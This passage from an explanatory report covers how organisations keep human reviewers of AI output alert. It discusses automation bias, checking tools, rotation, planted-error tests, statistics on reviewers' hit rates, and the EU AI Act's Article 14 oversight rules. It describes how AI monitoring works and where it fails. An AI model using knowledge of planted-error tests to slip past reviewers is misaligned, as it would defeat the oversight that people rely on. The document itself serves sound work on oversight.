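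Better checking tools can help too. Bowden, Long and Loft tested one in simulated air traffic control, where automation detected conflicts between aircraft and failed once. Participants with an optional tool for measuring whether two aircraft would conflict responded to the failure faster, and raised fewer false alarms, than those with only the automation. They were still slower than people who used the tool and looked for conflicts themselves. Both groups with the tool started using it on the conflict at about the same time, so the delay may have come from deciding whether to believe the tool or the automation.

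In code review, a similar tool could run a change on inputs the reviewer chooses. It should make a contradiction hard to dismiss, for example by showing the expected and actual totals side by side. The coding experiment described earlier suggests that the tool should also propose inputs specific to the task, since many participants ran checks that couldn't have exposed the error.

Taking over the automated task for a while can also restore attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in a flight simulation in 1996. People who monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes caught more of the automation's later failures than people whose engine monitoring stayed automated. The simulation lasted 90 minutes, so it doesn't show how often a code reviewer would need to take over the task over several months.

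### Remedies that are still proposals

Mitchell and colleagues propose a wider set of measures for people who oversee AI agents. Companies could rotate staff between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and divide long or high-stakes oversight into shifts. They could also ensure that nobody who benefits from an approval is responsible for giving it. The paper draws on earlier research but doesn't test these measures on people who oversee agents.

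The 1996 experiment supports a form of rotation in which people sometimes do the work themselves. The evidence for simple breaks is mixed. A half-hour break restored detection in Mackworth's clock test, but ten-minute breaks made no detectable difference to airport screeners over an hour. Neither result shows that a break would undo trust built up over weeks.

The same paper recommends watching the records for several warning signs. Reviews might get shorter while the approval rate stays constant, or take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Reviewers might disagree with the agent less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easy to collect, but like the approval records, they don't show whether reviewers are missing more errors.

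Mitchell and colleagues also suggest using a missed planted error to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. One miss is weak evidence that a reviewer's hit rate has fallen, because a fresh reviewer with a 75% hit rate misses a quarter of planted errors. Waiting for two misses in a row would wrongly flag that reviewer after about 6% of pairs of planted errors, and would flag a reviewer whose hit rate had fallen to 50% after 25% of pairs. Reviewers learn from either rule that they have missed something, so a company that wants an undisturbed decay curve should apply it only after the test.

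To find out whether a remedy works, the company should give it to a random half of the reviewers. If everyone gets a new checking tool and the hit rate rises, the tool may have helped, but so might the debriefing or the publicity about the first test.

### Retesting people who have seen a failure

Once reviewers have been through the first test and its debriefing, no later test can measure how they respond to a first failure.

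The cleanest solution is to keep some reviewers out of the first test and its debriefing. By the earlier calculation, showing that a remedy raises the late hit rate from 50% to 80% takes 78 people who are new to the test, 39 with the remedy and 39 without it. A company with 400 reviewers and a staff turnover of 15% a year hires about 60 new ones a year, so it would need almost 16 months to hire that many. New hires also differ from long-serving staff, so the company should assign them to the two groups at random rather than compare them with last year's reviewers.

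Alternatively, the company can test reviewers who have already seen the model fail, and say so when it reports the result. It plants new errors at the same rate in the work that both halves of the staff review, gives one half the remedy, and compares the share of planted errors each half catches over several months. The comparison is fair because both halves have seen failures. The test doesn't measure how well the remedy works on people who have never seen one, but experienced reviewers may be most of the workforce.

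Switching to a new model may restore some uncertainty about how reliable it is, but reviewers will still remember the test.

### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, published on the European Commission's website, requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also enable them to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output (automation bias). These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

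Article 14 doesn't require a test of whether overseers catch errors, whether they are fresh or have just seen a long reliable stretch. It sets no minimum hit rate and doesn't mention planted errors. For certain biometric identification systems, it requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. If each person wrongly confirms 40% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, 16% get past both. If both have relaxed because the system is usually right, they may make the same mistakes, and as many as 40% could get past both. Adding a second person therefore doesn't remove the need to test.

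Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that providers have the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, but deployers, the organisations that use the systems, control many of its causes, such as workload and the working environment. The Act gives no explicit guidance on how to raise awareness, and providers may treat a short notice as enough. The driving experiments described earlier suggest that it often won't be, since some drivers crashed even after a class on the car's limits. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should require measures that make over-reliance less likely. On that reading, a test like the one in the running example would be useful evidence of compliance, though Article 14 would still not require it.

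The rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and asylum, and to August 2, 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A model that writes ordinary business software would probably not count as high-risk.

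Technical standards could eventually require more than the article does. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. Systems that meet these standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. If a standard on human oversight included a test with known errors, many providers would have a strong reason to run one.
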